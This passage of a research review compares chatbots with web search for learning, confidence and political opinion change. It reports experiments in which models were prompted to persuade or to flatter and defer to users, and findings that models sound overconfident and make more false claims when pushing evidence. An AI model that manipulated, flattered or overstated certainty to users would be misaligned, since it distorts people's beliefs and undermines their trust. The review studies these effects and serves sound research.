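The two tools might have supplied different information, so the second experiment held the facts constant. Its 1,979 participants each typed one query and saw the same prepared facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on healthier lifestyles, held the platform constant by comparing ordinary Google links with Google's AI Overview, a summary written by a language model.

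*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who read AI summaries spent less time learning and said they learned fewer new things. They also put less time and thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) adds that the advice was shorter, less factual and more generic.

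Melumad and Yun judged depth from participants' own reports and from the advice they wrote, using software to compare how many facts each text contained and how similar the texts were to one another. They also showed the advice to other people, who did not know which tool the writer had used. These readers found the advice of chatbot users less informative and helpful, and were less willing to follow it. The readers' ratings are the most convincing evidence because they do not depend on how the writers felt about their own learning.

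Written advice is an indirect measure of understanding. Someone who learned ten facts but wrote down only four would look no better informed than someone who learned four. Participants' effort could vary because, as Hedrih points out, their pay did not depend on the quality of what they wrote. Asking people to explain a fact or apply it to a new case would better separate knowledge from effort. Later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally, so the result is not limited to advice for a hypothetical friend about a vegetable garden.

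Adding sources to the chatbot did not help much. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links. Only about one in four clicked on any links, and those who used this version still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who was not involved, told Science News Explores that people could regain some of the benefits of searching by following the links or checking the facts. The experiments therefore measure what people typically do with a chatbot, which may be much less than they could do with it.

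Earlier studies of students found similar results. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with ChatGPT 3.5 or Google, and concluded that the chatbot reduced students' mental effort but made their research shallower. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another experiment, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater mental engagement but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional study methods.

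### A smaller study that found no difference

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen expected a similar result in their study, which asked people to list arguments on debated topics. They preregistered predictions that chatbot users would list fewer new arguments than search users and show less critical reasoning, but neither prediction held.

Each participant received one of four statements, on banning bottled water, the value of social media, vegetarianism or school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against it and gave their own opinion. They then researched it with the chatbot or with a search engine that drew its results from Brave, and wrote their arguments and opinion again. The researchers set no time limit and required at least one query or prompt.

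| Outcome | Chatbot | Search |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Critical reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Certainty about own opinion (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Feeling of having learned something (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.10 |
| Opinion unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Time spent on research | 479 seconds | 329 seconds |

Time spent on research was the only clear difference between the groups. Chatbot users spent 46% longer and listed 7% more new arguments, so they gained fewer arguments per minute (0.35 against 0.47). Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot may have been more engaging, or that its long replies took longer to read. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, chatbot users were quicker, and the extra time in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study may have made up for some loss of depth.

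The study was too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect. The researchers calculated that they needed 202 people for a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.5), and they ended up with 194. Judging by the reported standard errors, the number of new arguments each person listed had a standard deviation of about 2. A *d* of 0.5 is therefore a difference of about one argument, when the average person listed fewer than three.

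The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from about 0.4 fewer arguments with the chatbot to about 0.8 more. This is reasonable evidence against a large loss, but chatbot users could still have gained 15% fewer arguments than search users. Melumad and Yun's second experiment had about ten times as many people, enough to detect an effect roughly a third as large. Both results could be right if chatbots reduce depth only slightly.

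Differences between the tasks would also make a loss of depth easier to see in Melumad and Yun's experiments. Most people know little about planting a vegetable garden but have heard the arguments about school uniforms many times. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen acknowledge that this familiarity may have left little to learn. On their main measure, a vague, generic argument also scores the same as a specific one, and Melumad and Yun found that chatbot users' writing was generic.

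The study also cannot show that either tool taught people anything, because every participant did some research. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before their research from the number they listed afterwards. When they saw that most people did not repeat their earlier arguments, they counted new arguments instead. But people may well think of different arguments the second time they face a question, even without research. The critical reasoning score has a similar weakness, because it came only from explanations people wrote after their research and may reflect how well they reasoned beforehand.

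Participants' characteristics mattered more than the tool, at least descriptively. People with strong opinions at the start listed fewer new arguments and reasoned less critically, whichever tool they used. The sample was unusual, with 68% living in South Africa and 87% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

The two sets of results suggest that chatbot summaries leave people with somewhat shallower knowledge of unfamiliar practical topics than web search does, particularly when people stop after the first answer. There is little evidence of a similar difference for familiar debates, though no study has had a large enough sample to detect a small one.

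### When confidence rises and accuracy does not

*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), a small German study, shows how much confidence can differ from accuracy. In the study, 22 people answered four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments before and after researching them, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. For their research, they could use a search engine, a GPT-3.5 chatbot or both, shown side by side on the screen. The correct answers came from Cochrane's reviews of the medical evidence.

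| Question (correct answer) | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (no) | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (no) | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |

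Across all four questions, participants gave 56 correct answers out of 88 before their research and 54 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 2.5 to 5.5. They were slightly more confident in their answers about traction, 14% of which were correct, than in their answers about melatonin, 95% of which were correct.

The share of people answering "yes" rose on every question, so research seems to have persuaded participants that treatments work, whether or not they do. Aslett and colleagues similarly found that searching made people more likely to believe the news stories they looked up, whether true or false. Web pages and chatbot replies may well contain more about a treatment's possible benefits than about the lack of good evidence for it.

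The study cannot show which tool inflated confidence more, because participants chose which tools to use. Those who only searched were right 77% of the time, and those who used only the chatbot 76%. Those who used both were right 47% of the time, at least partly because they tended to use both on the two questions they knew least about. In the 17 chatbot-only sessions, participants checked an answer only once, by asking the chatbot for studies. But across all 88 sessions, the correlation between using at least one verification method and answering correctly was only 0.03.

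### How sure the chatbot sounds

A chatbot's reply can sound hesitant or certain, whereas a page of search results has no single tone. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of AI replies in an experiment with 304 Americans. Participants rated each belief on a scale from 0 to 100, read a reply from an AI system and then rated the belief again. Some replies used hedges such as "might", others used emphatic words such as "undoubtedly", and the rest used neither. The researchers also varied how many facts, figures and sources the replies contained.

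In the fact-checking half of the task, where the system was always right, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0% and people's beliefs moved towards the ends of the scale. Belief strength changed less in the other half, which covered matters of opinion.

Detailed replies in the neutral tone changed beliefs most. Emphatic replies also shifted beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model wrote in the neutral tone by default, without hedges. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), readers take plain statements without hedges for confident ones, so they may not hear this tone as neutral. A chatbot's ordinary style, with some detail added, may therefore be close to the most influential one. The experiment had no search arm, so it cannot show whether web pages are less influential.

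People also tend to be more confident when the AI system is more certain. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Averaged over the three versions of the experiment, confidence was about 0.25 points higher when the system's certainty was high rather than low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct rather than incorrect. These differences are small, and they may partly reflect some questions being easier for both the system and the participants. Still, confidence should ideally depend much more on whether the advice was correct.

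In principle, chatbots have an advantage over search because they can attach an estimate of their own reliability to every answer. Well-calibrated estimates would help people decide what to check, but the estimates are not yet good enough. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own, and better calibrated when the answer appears in the user's message. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it has just written is therefore a poor check.

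Training may make the problem worse. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) traces some of the models' overconfidence to training on people's preferences, which favor answers that sound certain. But chatbots can also reduce users' overconfidence, as the Californian voter-guide chatbot tested by Ash and colleagues did.

### Searching makes people feel knowledgeable

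Search also raises confidence, and the act of searching seems to contribute. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 Americans nine questions with answers written by language models. Some answers were correct, some were subtly wrong (one claimed that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines) and some were absurd. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three fixed Google results for each question, and the third did its own Google search. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy and their confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 5.

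| What people had besides the model's answer | Accuracy rating: correct / subtly wrong / absurd answers | Confidence: correct / subtly wrong / absurd answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.98 / 3.66 / 3.01 | 3.91 / 3.53 / 3.74 |
| Three fixed search results | 3.99 / 3.37 / 2.65 | 4.09 / 3.57 / 3.68 |
| Their own search | 4.16 / 3.42 / 2.63 | 4.32 / 3.73 / 3.90 |

Both kinds of search helped people tell correct answers from subtly wrong ones. The gap between their ratings of the two was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with their own search. Some of the extra confidence was therefore justified. However, the questions were favourable to search, since about 91% of the results contained a correct answer. Even with this help, people rated the subtly wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale.

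People who searched for themselves were also more confident than people who read the fixed results, although the two groups rated the wrong answers almost identically. For absurd answers, the difference in confidence was 0.22 points (*p* = 0.033). Nahar and colleagues found no difference in quality between the two sets of results, and suggest that people felt surer because they controlled the search. The searchers could also open pages and read further, which may have given them better grounds for their confidence.

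Older experiments make a stronger case that searching creates unearned confidence. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments and found that looking up explanations online made people rate their own knowledge more highly. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content read. It also extended to subjects people had not looked up, as Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge* reported. Higher ratings on unrelated subjects can't reflect anything people learned from the search, because learning how a zip works doesn't help anyone explain tornadoes. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

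Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching.

This makes search a doubtful baseline for confidence. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's two groups may have been almost equally certain of their opinions only because both tools inflated certainty by the same amount. The study measured certainty only once, after participants had done their research, so it cannot rule this out. Adding a group that read the same facts without searching or chatting would help show whether this happened.

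In Melumad and Yun's results, chatbot users felt that they had learned less than search users did. If searching inflates people's sense of their own knowledge, part of that gap may come from search users overrating what they had learned, rather than from chatbot users learning less, and the chatbot users may have judged themselves more accurately. Such overrating would not explain why readers who did not know which tool the writers had used preferred the search users' advice.

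## Opinion change and the choice of comparison group

Opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers can only measure which way they move and how far. Luettgau and colleagues did this in the British trial in which people researched two of four political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots clearly moved political opinions compared with one baseline but had no detectable effect compared with another.

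### One trial, two baselines

For each topic, participants rated five progressive and five conservative statements, mostly in opposing pairs. For example, one statement was that prisons should rehabilitate offenders, and another was that prisons should punish them. As with the true and false statements, the pairing cancels out any general tendency to agree more.

People who researched a topic moved towards the progressive statements and away from the conservative ones, compared with their answers on topics they had not researched. The effect was 0.23 in log-odds (credible interval 0.13 to 0.33), the same unit as the accuracy results. If both kinds of statement contributed equally, research multiplied the odds of a higher rating for a progressive statement by about 1.12, which would raise agreement from 50% to about 53%.

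The difference between chatbot and search was only 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16). If 0.23 is the average of the two groups, the shift was about 0.24 with a chatbot and 0.22 with search. A report could therefore correctly give the effect of chatbots as either 0.24, the shift with a chatbot, or 0.02, the difference from search.

The 0.02 difference is also imprecise. At one end of its interval, chatbots would have shifted opinions by 0.17 and search by 0.29. At the other end, the figures would be 0.31 and 0.15, so chatbots would have had about twice the effect of search.

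Unresearched topics are a good but imperfect baseline, because the same people answered all the questions. Reading about the cost of prisons may also change what someone thinks about the cost of housing asylum seekers. If opinions on the unresearched topics drifted in the same direction for this reason, 0.23 understates the effect of research. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had no such baseline, so nobody knows how many of their participants would have changed their opinion without research.

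Luettgau and colleagues also looked for changes in extremism and found almost no difference between the tools (0.004, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.13). But they counted only moves from one side of the scale to the other, so a move from mild to strong agreement did not count. They also set the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale at 3.5 instead of 4, so moving from neutral to mild disagreement counted as changing sides, but moving from neutral to mild agreement did not. The result is weak evidence about whether either tool makes people more extreme.

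### What could have moved both groups

The least worrying explanation for the shift is that people responded to evidence, since research also made them better informed. However, the facts tested in the trial did not all favour progressives. The statements counted as true included an estimate that reaching net zero would cost over £300 billion, and a finding that migrants from outside the EU cost the British economy more than they contribute. People also read far more than the tested facts, so it is unknown whether what they learned favoured one side overall.

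*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. It compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues and questions experts. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest chatted about travel as a placebo.

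The policy conversations tended to move opinion on a proposal in the same direction that deliberation had moved it in earlier polls (*p* = 0.02 for questions on American politics and 0.01 for questions on AI). The travel conversations showed no such pattern. This suggests that chatbots change minds partly by supplying reasons, as deliberation does. But the travel group was a third as large as the policy group, so a similar pattern would have been harder to detect. Deliberation had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbots did not.

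A second possibility is that web pages and chatbots share a slant, which is plausible because language models learn from much of the same text that search engines index. A slant can influence people without any false statements. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reported on a study in which accurate history summaries, written by chatbots in reply to neutral questions, shifted readers' opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a policy unfamiliar to many Americans. AI search answers that favoured or opposed the policy strongly affected attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect.

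These experiments show that a slant could produce the British result, but they don't show that the British sources were slanted. In Luettgau and colleagues' national survey, about half of those who had used chatbots for political information thought the replies had influenced their perspective. Among those who reported a direction, 63% said it was liberal and 37% conservative. These answers don't show whether a slant or good evidence influenced people, because they would answer the same way in either case.

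The choice of statements may also matter. The progressive statements on COVID-19 said that lockdowns were necessary and that the government's messages about vaccine risks were accurate, which were roughly the official positions during the pandemic. A general shift towards official or expert opinion would therefore look like a shift to the left on this topic, but might look like a shift to the right on topics where experts side with conservatives. The published estimate pools all four topics, which hides any such difference.

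Participants may also have guessed the aim of the study, since they answered the same questions before and after their research. This could explain why they changed their answers, but it would explain a shift toward progressive answers only if they thought the researchers wanted one.

Finally, people may have looked for support for what they already believed. Across all the experiments, 48% of participants supported Labour, the Liberal Democrats or the Greens, and 23% supported the Conservatives or Reform UK. If everyone's searches returned material they agreed with, a sample like this would move left on average even though its conservatives moved right.

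| Possible cause of the shift | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Response to evidence | Whether opinions moved more on factual matters, such as whether better prisons reduce crime, than on values, and more among people who learned more |
| Shared slant | Blind ratings of the pages and replies people saw, and a trial that randomly assigns accurate material with different emphases |
| Choice of statements | Results by topic, with added topics on which expert opinion is closer to the conservative side |
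| Guessing the aim | Random variation in what people are told about the study's purpose, and a later survey that seems unrelated |
| Confirming existing beliefs | Separate results for people who started on the left and on the right |

Evidence and a slant shared by the sources seem the most likely causes, and the published results cannot separate them. A comparison with search removes the effects of all five causes to the extent that they affect both tools equally. This is useful if people were guessing the study's aim, which happens only in a study, but it is a drawback if the sources share a slant, because that would also influence users outside the study.

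### Why persuasive instructions seemed to do nothing

Luettgau and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,711 people to see whether instructions could make GPT-4o more influential. The baseline was GPT-4o with its default prompt. One group of 355 people used a version with instructions to persuade them. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose one of two opposite sets of five opinions, and the model had to argue for that set using only accurate information. Another group of 488 people used a sycophantic version, which received each person's opinions and instructions to flatter and defer to that person.

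The paper concludes that neither prompt changed people's views more than the default chatbot did, but the coefficient it reports, 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12), measures whether people became better at telling true statements from false ones. The result is good evidence that the prompts did not leave people much worse informed. However, a model that argues from accurate facts could change opinions a lot without affecting this coefficient.

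Even the opinion questions could have missed the effect, because some of the assigned opinions were progressive and others conservative. Suppose the default chatbot moves people 0.23 towards progressive views, and the persuasive version adds 0.40 towards whichever side it argues for. People assigned to the progressive side then move by 0.63, and people assigned to the conservative side by −0.17. The average is 0.23, the same as with the default chatbot, although the persuasion worked on both groups.

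As with biased rankings, the remedy is to score each answer by whether it moved towards the assigned side, but the paper's statistical model has no term for that side. Sycophancy poses a similar problem, since flattery should push people further in whichever direction they already leaned. Luettgau and colleagues could rerun both analyses on their existing data.

Using a default chatbot as the baseline does not explain the problem here. The side is drawn at random for each user and is not given to the default chatbot, so any lean the chatbot has will move half of its users towards the assigned side and half away from it. The average movement towards the assigned side should be about zero, as in a placebo group. The choice of baseline matters much more when a persuasive chatbot always argues for the same side.

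A small experiment shows that a chatbot's instructions can have a visible effect when the comparison group talks to another chatbot. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. With only 83 participants, these figures are rough, and the difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no group without a conversation, so most of the 31% might have given a different answer the second time anyway.

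### Persuasion measured against a placebo

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion use a baseline with no persuasion, and they find large effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models that were current in the second half of 2025 on 19,145 people. They showed the control group a 30-second video unrelated to politics. They measured agreement with a single policy on a five-point scale, and also converted the results into the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

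In the first experiment, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Support was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the placebo group. On the other issue, chatbots argued against a $15 federal minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. On the five-point scale, both effects were a little over half a point.

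The immigration half of this experiment had several possible baselines. Some people watched a campaign advertisement, which raised support by 13.5 points. The chatbots had prompts that told them either just to persuade or to persuade with facts and evidence. The next table compares the chatbots given the evidence prompt with each of the other groups.

| Comparison group | Difference in support for the tuition policy |
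|---|---|
| Unrelated video | +19.6 points |
| Campaign advertisement | +6.1 points |
| Chatbots with the plain prompt | −1.4 points |

Both kinds of chatbot moved about a fifth of the participants to their side. If Chen and colleagues had used only the last comparison, they would have missed this and found only that the evidence prompt made no difference.

The second experiment had 6,157 participants, and each chatbot argued against the participant's initial view. The effects are again percentage-point differences from the placebo group.

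| Model | Overall | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Every model had more success with the liberal position, which was to support the policy on both issues. Chen and colleagues point out that the two columns involve different people, since opponents of a policy heard the case for it and supporters heard the case against it. Another possible explanation is that ordinary information on these issues moves people in the liberal direction, as it seems to have done in Britain. A comparison group using a default chatbot would have shown how much of the 26.2 points came from the instruction to persuade.

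The placebo was also much shorter than the treatment, in which conversations could last up to 500 seconds. Some of the effect might come from thinking about the issue for longer, though this alone would hardly move people towards whichever side the chatbot took.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found effects of a similar kind with 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. Conversations with a persuasive chatbot moved opinions an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot, the effect was 15.2 points.

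### Which difference explains the gap

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are the most useful comparison with the British null result because differences in the model or the participants are unlikely to explain why only one team found persuasion. Both teams worked at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited British adults through Prolific, and used GPT-4o. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

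| Study | Task | Instructions to the model | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, main trial | Research two topics | None to persuade | Search, and topics not researched | Agreement with progressive and conservative statements |
| Luettgau and colleagues, prompting experiment | Research two topics | Argue truthfully for a random side, or flatter | Default GPT-4o | Telling true statements from false (the only coefficient reported) |
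| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discuss one issue | Persuade | No persuasive conversation | Agreement with the chatbot's side |
| Chen and colleagues | Discuss one issue | Persuade | Unrelated video | Agreement with the chatbot's side |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discuss one policy area | None to persuade | Chat about travel | Support for policy proposals |

The outcome measured is by far the most likely explanation. The two persuasion studies measured movement towards the chatbot's side, but the reported result of the British prompting experiment did not. This difference alone could produce a null result, however persuasive the chatbot was.

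The task may also have weakened the persuasion. When people discuss a single issue with a chatbot, it can answer their objections. The British participants were looking for facts, asked their own questions, and used a chatbot that had to promote five opinions at once. This is closer to how people normally use an AI adviser, so it would be valuable to know how persuasive chatbots are under these conditions.

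The instruction to be truthful probably matters less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence, although those chatbots also made more false claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive (−0.73 points, *p* = 0.157).

Opinions can also differ in how easily they change. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is less than half the average shift Hackenburg and colleagues found, perhaps because people hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies.

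The default chatbots in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment moved opinions less than the chatbots told to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. The instructions to persuade may explain the difference, but the experiments also took place in different countries and covered different issues. Measuring the effect of the instructions would require randomly assigning people to default or persuasive chatbots within one trial.

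### A trial with four groups

Such a trial would randomly assign people to do no research, use a search engine, consult a default AI adviser, or consult one instructed to persuade. Taylor and Richey included the first three groups but measured learning rather than opinion.

The researchers would also draw one side of the issue at random for each participant, and only the persuasive adviser would be told which side. In the other groups, the draw would be used only for scoring. The researchers could then score all four groups in two ways, by movement towards progressive views and by movement towards the side drawn. The first score would detect a general drift, such as the one in the British trial, and the second would detect deliberate persuasion.

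The group that does no research needs another task. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group used the same chat interface as the other groups but discussed topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Hewitt and colleagues needed a placebo of this kind because half of their topics were about chatbots, and using one might itself have changed people's views. They told the chatbot to discuss only travel, in case participants brought up the policy questions they had just answered.

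*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a trial with two placebos: a chat about whether cats or dogs are better, and a game of Space Invaders. Comparing the two shows whether chatting itself has an effect. In a four-group trial, half of the no-research group could chat about travel and the other half could search for travel information, which would give each tool a matching placebo.

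*Synthetic Contact* also illustrates the danger of excluding participants after random assignment. The trial excluded some people, including those who switched browser tabs more than twice during the task, which left 198 in the political conversation, 244 in the pet chat and 237 in the game. If the 753 participants started in equal groups, the exclusions removed about 21% of the first group but only 3% and 6% of the others. The remaining people may then differ between groups in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. A trial with a search group could not use the tab-switching rule, because people often switch tabs when they search.

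A study's control group may also talk to the persuasive chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the control group saw a blank screen before the conversation, while the other groups read warnings about possible bias in the model. Because every group talked to the same chatbot, comparing them measures the effect of the warnings but not how persuasive the chatbot was.

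### How many people the trial would need

The number of people a trial needs depends on the square of the difference it has to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

The following example uses invented effects on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. Search moves people 3 points towards progressive views, the default adviser moves them 4, and the persuasive adviser moves them 9 points towards the side drawn.

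| Contrast | Question it answers | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search − no research | Does searching move opinions in one direction? | 3 | 698 |
| Default adviser − no research | Does an ordinary chatbot do so? | 4 | 393 |
| Default adviser − search | Does it matter which tool people use? | 1 | 6,280 |
| Persuasive adviser − default adviser | What do the instructions add? | 9 | 78 |
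| Persuasive adviser − no research | How far can whoever writes the instructions move people? | 9 | 78 |

The last two contrasts are equal only because the researchers randomly choose which side the persuasive adviser argues for. If it always argued for the progressive side and moved people 10 points, its effect would be 10 points compared with no research but only 6 compared with the default adviser.

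Comparing search with the default adviser takes 16 times as many people as comparing the default adviser with no research. Both tools move opinions, and the difference between their effects is much smaller than either effect, but the random variation between people is just as large. Four equal groups of 6,280 would require about 25,000 participants. The researchers could use roughly 13,000 instead by putting 6,280 people in each of the search and default groups, 400 in the no-research group and 100 in the persuasive group.

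In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and chatbots given only a basic instruction to persuade moved them by 8.3 points. Detecting the 2.3-point difference between the prompts takes about 20 times as many people as detecting the 10.6-point effect. The researchers could measure the smaller difference only because they had tens of thousands of participants.

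The intervals in the British trial imply similar sample sizes. The trial had 1,147 participants. With its design, about 440 would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting the overall shift of 0.23, but the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between chatbot and search would take about 18,000.

A study would need about 9,000 people to show that the two tools have practically equivalent effects on opinion if the estimate were exactly zero, and about 25,000 if it stayed at 0.02. Both figures are higher than those for accuracy because the interval for opinion change is wider.

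These figures are all for opinions measured straight after the task. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If effects shrink to 40% of their original size, detecting them takes about six times as many people. In the invented example, detecting the difference between search and the default adviser would then take about 39,000 people in each group.

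## Search pages that already contain AI answers

Researchers who include a search group in a trial have to define what counts as search. Luettgau and colleagues used a search engine without AI features, but Google now often places an answer from a language model above its links. In an ordinary search group today, many people would therefore read a model's answer before opening a web page, and some would never open one.

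### What a results page contains in late 2026

Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024 and AI Mode in 2025. An AI Overview is an answer box in which a language model summarises web pages, and AI Mode turns the search into a conversation with the model. Bing and China's Baidu have similar features. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes the overviews together with the company's ranking system, so they draw on web pages as well as on what the model learned in training. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies does much the same. Language models have also written some of the ordinary pages in the search index, and hiding the overview doesn't remove those pages.

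AI Overviews have spread quickly. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found them on about 18% of the Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a field experiment, found them on about 42% of its participants' searches in early 2026. *About Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* (Search Engine Roundtable) reports similar figures from two companies that track web use, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. AI Mode is still much less common, accounting for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

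These averages understate how often overviews would appear in a trial about beliefs. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in Agarwal and Sen's data, overviews appeared on 53% of queries for information, but only 15% of queries for a particular site and 6% of queries related to a purchase or similar action. The share can be far higher for some sets of queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Google produced overviews for 97.0% of the English queries in its sample and 97.6% of the Chinese ones.

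Google's product may soon stop separating search from AI. On an earnings call in October 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into one experience, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Market analysts, like experimenters, have trouble telling the two apart. One regular report on AI use has stopped comparing AI used for search with search engines because the comparison is no longer reliable, as Southern (2026) explains in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

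### How summaries change clicking

Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of AI overviews with a browser extension that more than 1,000 Americans installed for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed the overviews and moved the links up. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

On searches where Google would normally have shown an overview, people opened 0.38 external links per search with the overview and 0.61 without it. They opened no external links in 72% of these searches with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that would not have had an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

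The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. For overviews lower down, people opened 0.68 links per search with the overview and 0.69 without it. But Google does not place overviews at random, so queries with an overview at the top may differ from those with one lower down.

Chapekis and colleagues found a similar pattern without an experiment. People clicked on a search result after 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview after only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. These shares are lower than Agarwal and Sen's partly because they count only what a person did immediately after each visit. Chapekis and colleagues recorded the searches in March but collected the results pages in April, so they may have misclassified some searches if Google changed the page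 in between.

Google argues that its AI features help websites because half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate there than from search overall, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). This could be true even if total clicks fell, because the figure is a share of sites rather than visits. The same article describes an independent check of ten sites, which found an average click-through rate of 2.7% from AI features and 7.1% from regular search. One consultant found high rates for login pages and free tools but rates close to zero for definitions, which are more like factual research than logins are.

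People who don't open any pages can learn only from the results page itself. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million search results for *The Rise of AI Search* and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results and cited fewer highly credible sources. References also made people trust AI answers more, even when the references were wrong.

### Biased answer boxes and a simulated voice assistant

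Answer boxes could influence opinions before language models wrote the answers. Since 2014, Google has shown featured snippets, short answers that usually come from a single web page. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues tested how far such answers could shift votes, using the mock search engine and the unfamiliar Australian candidates from the earlier ranking experiments.

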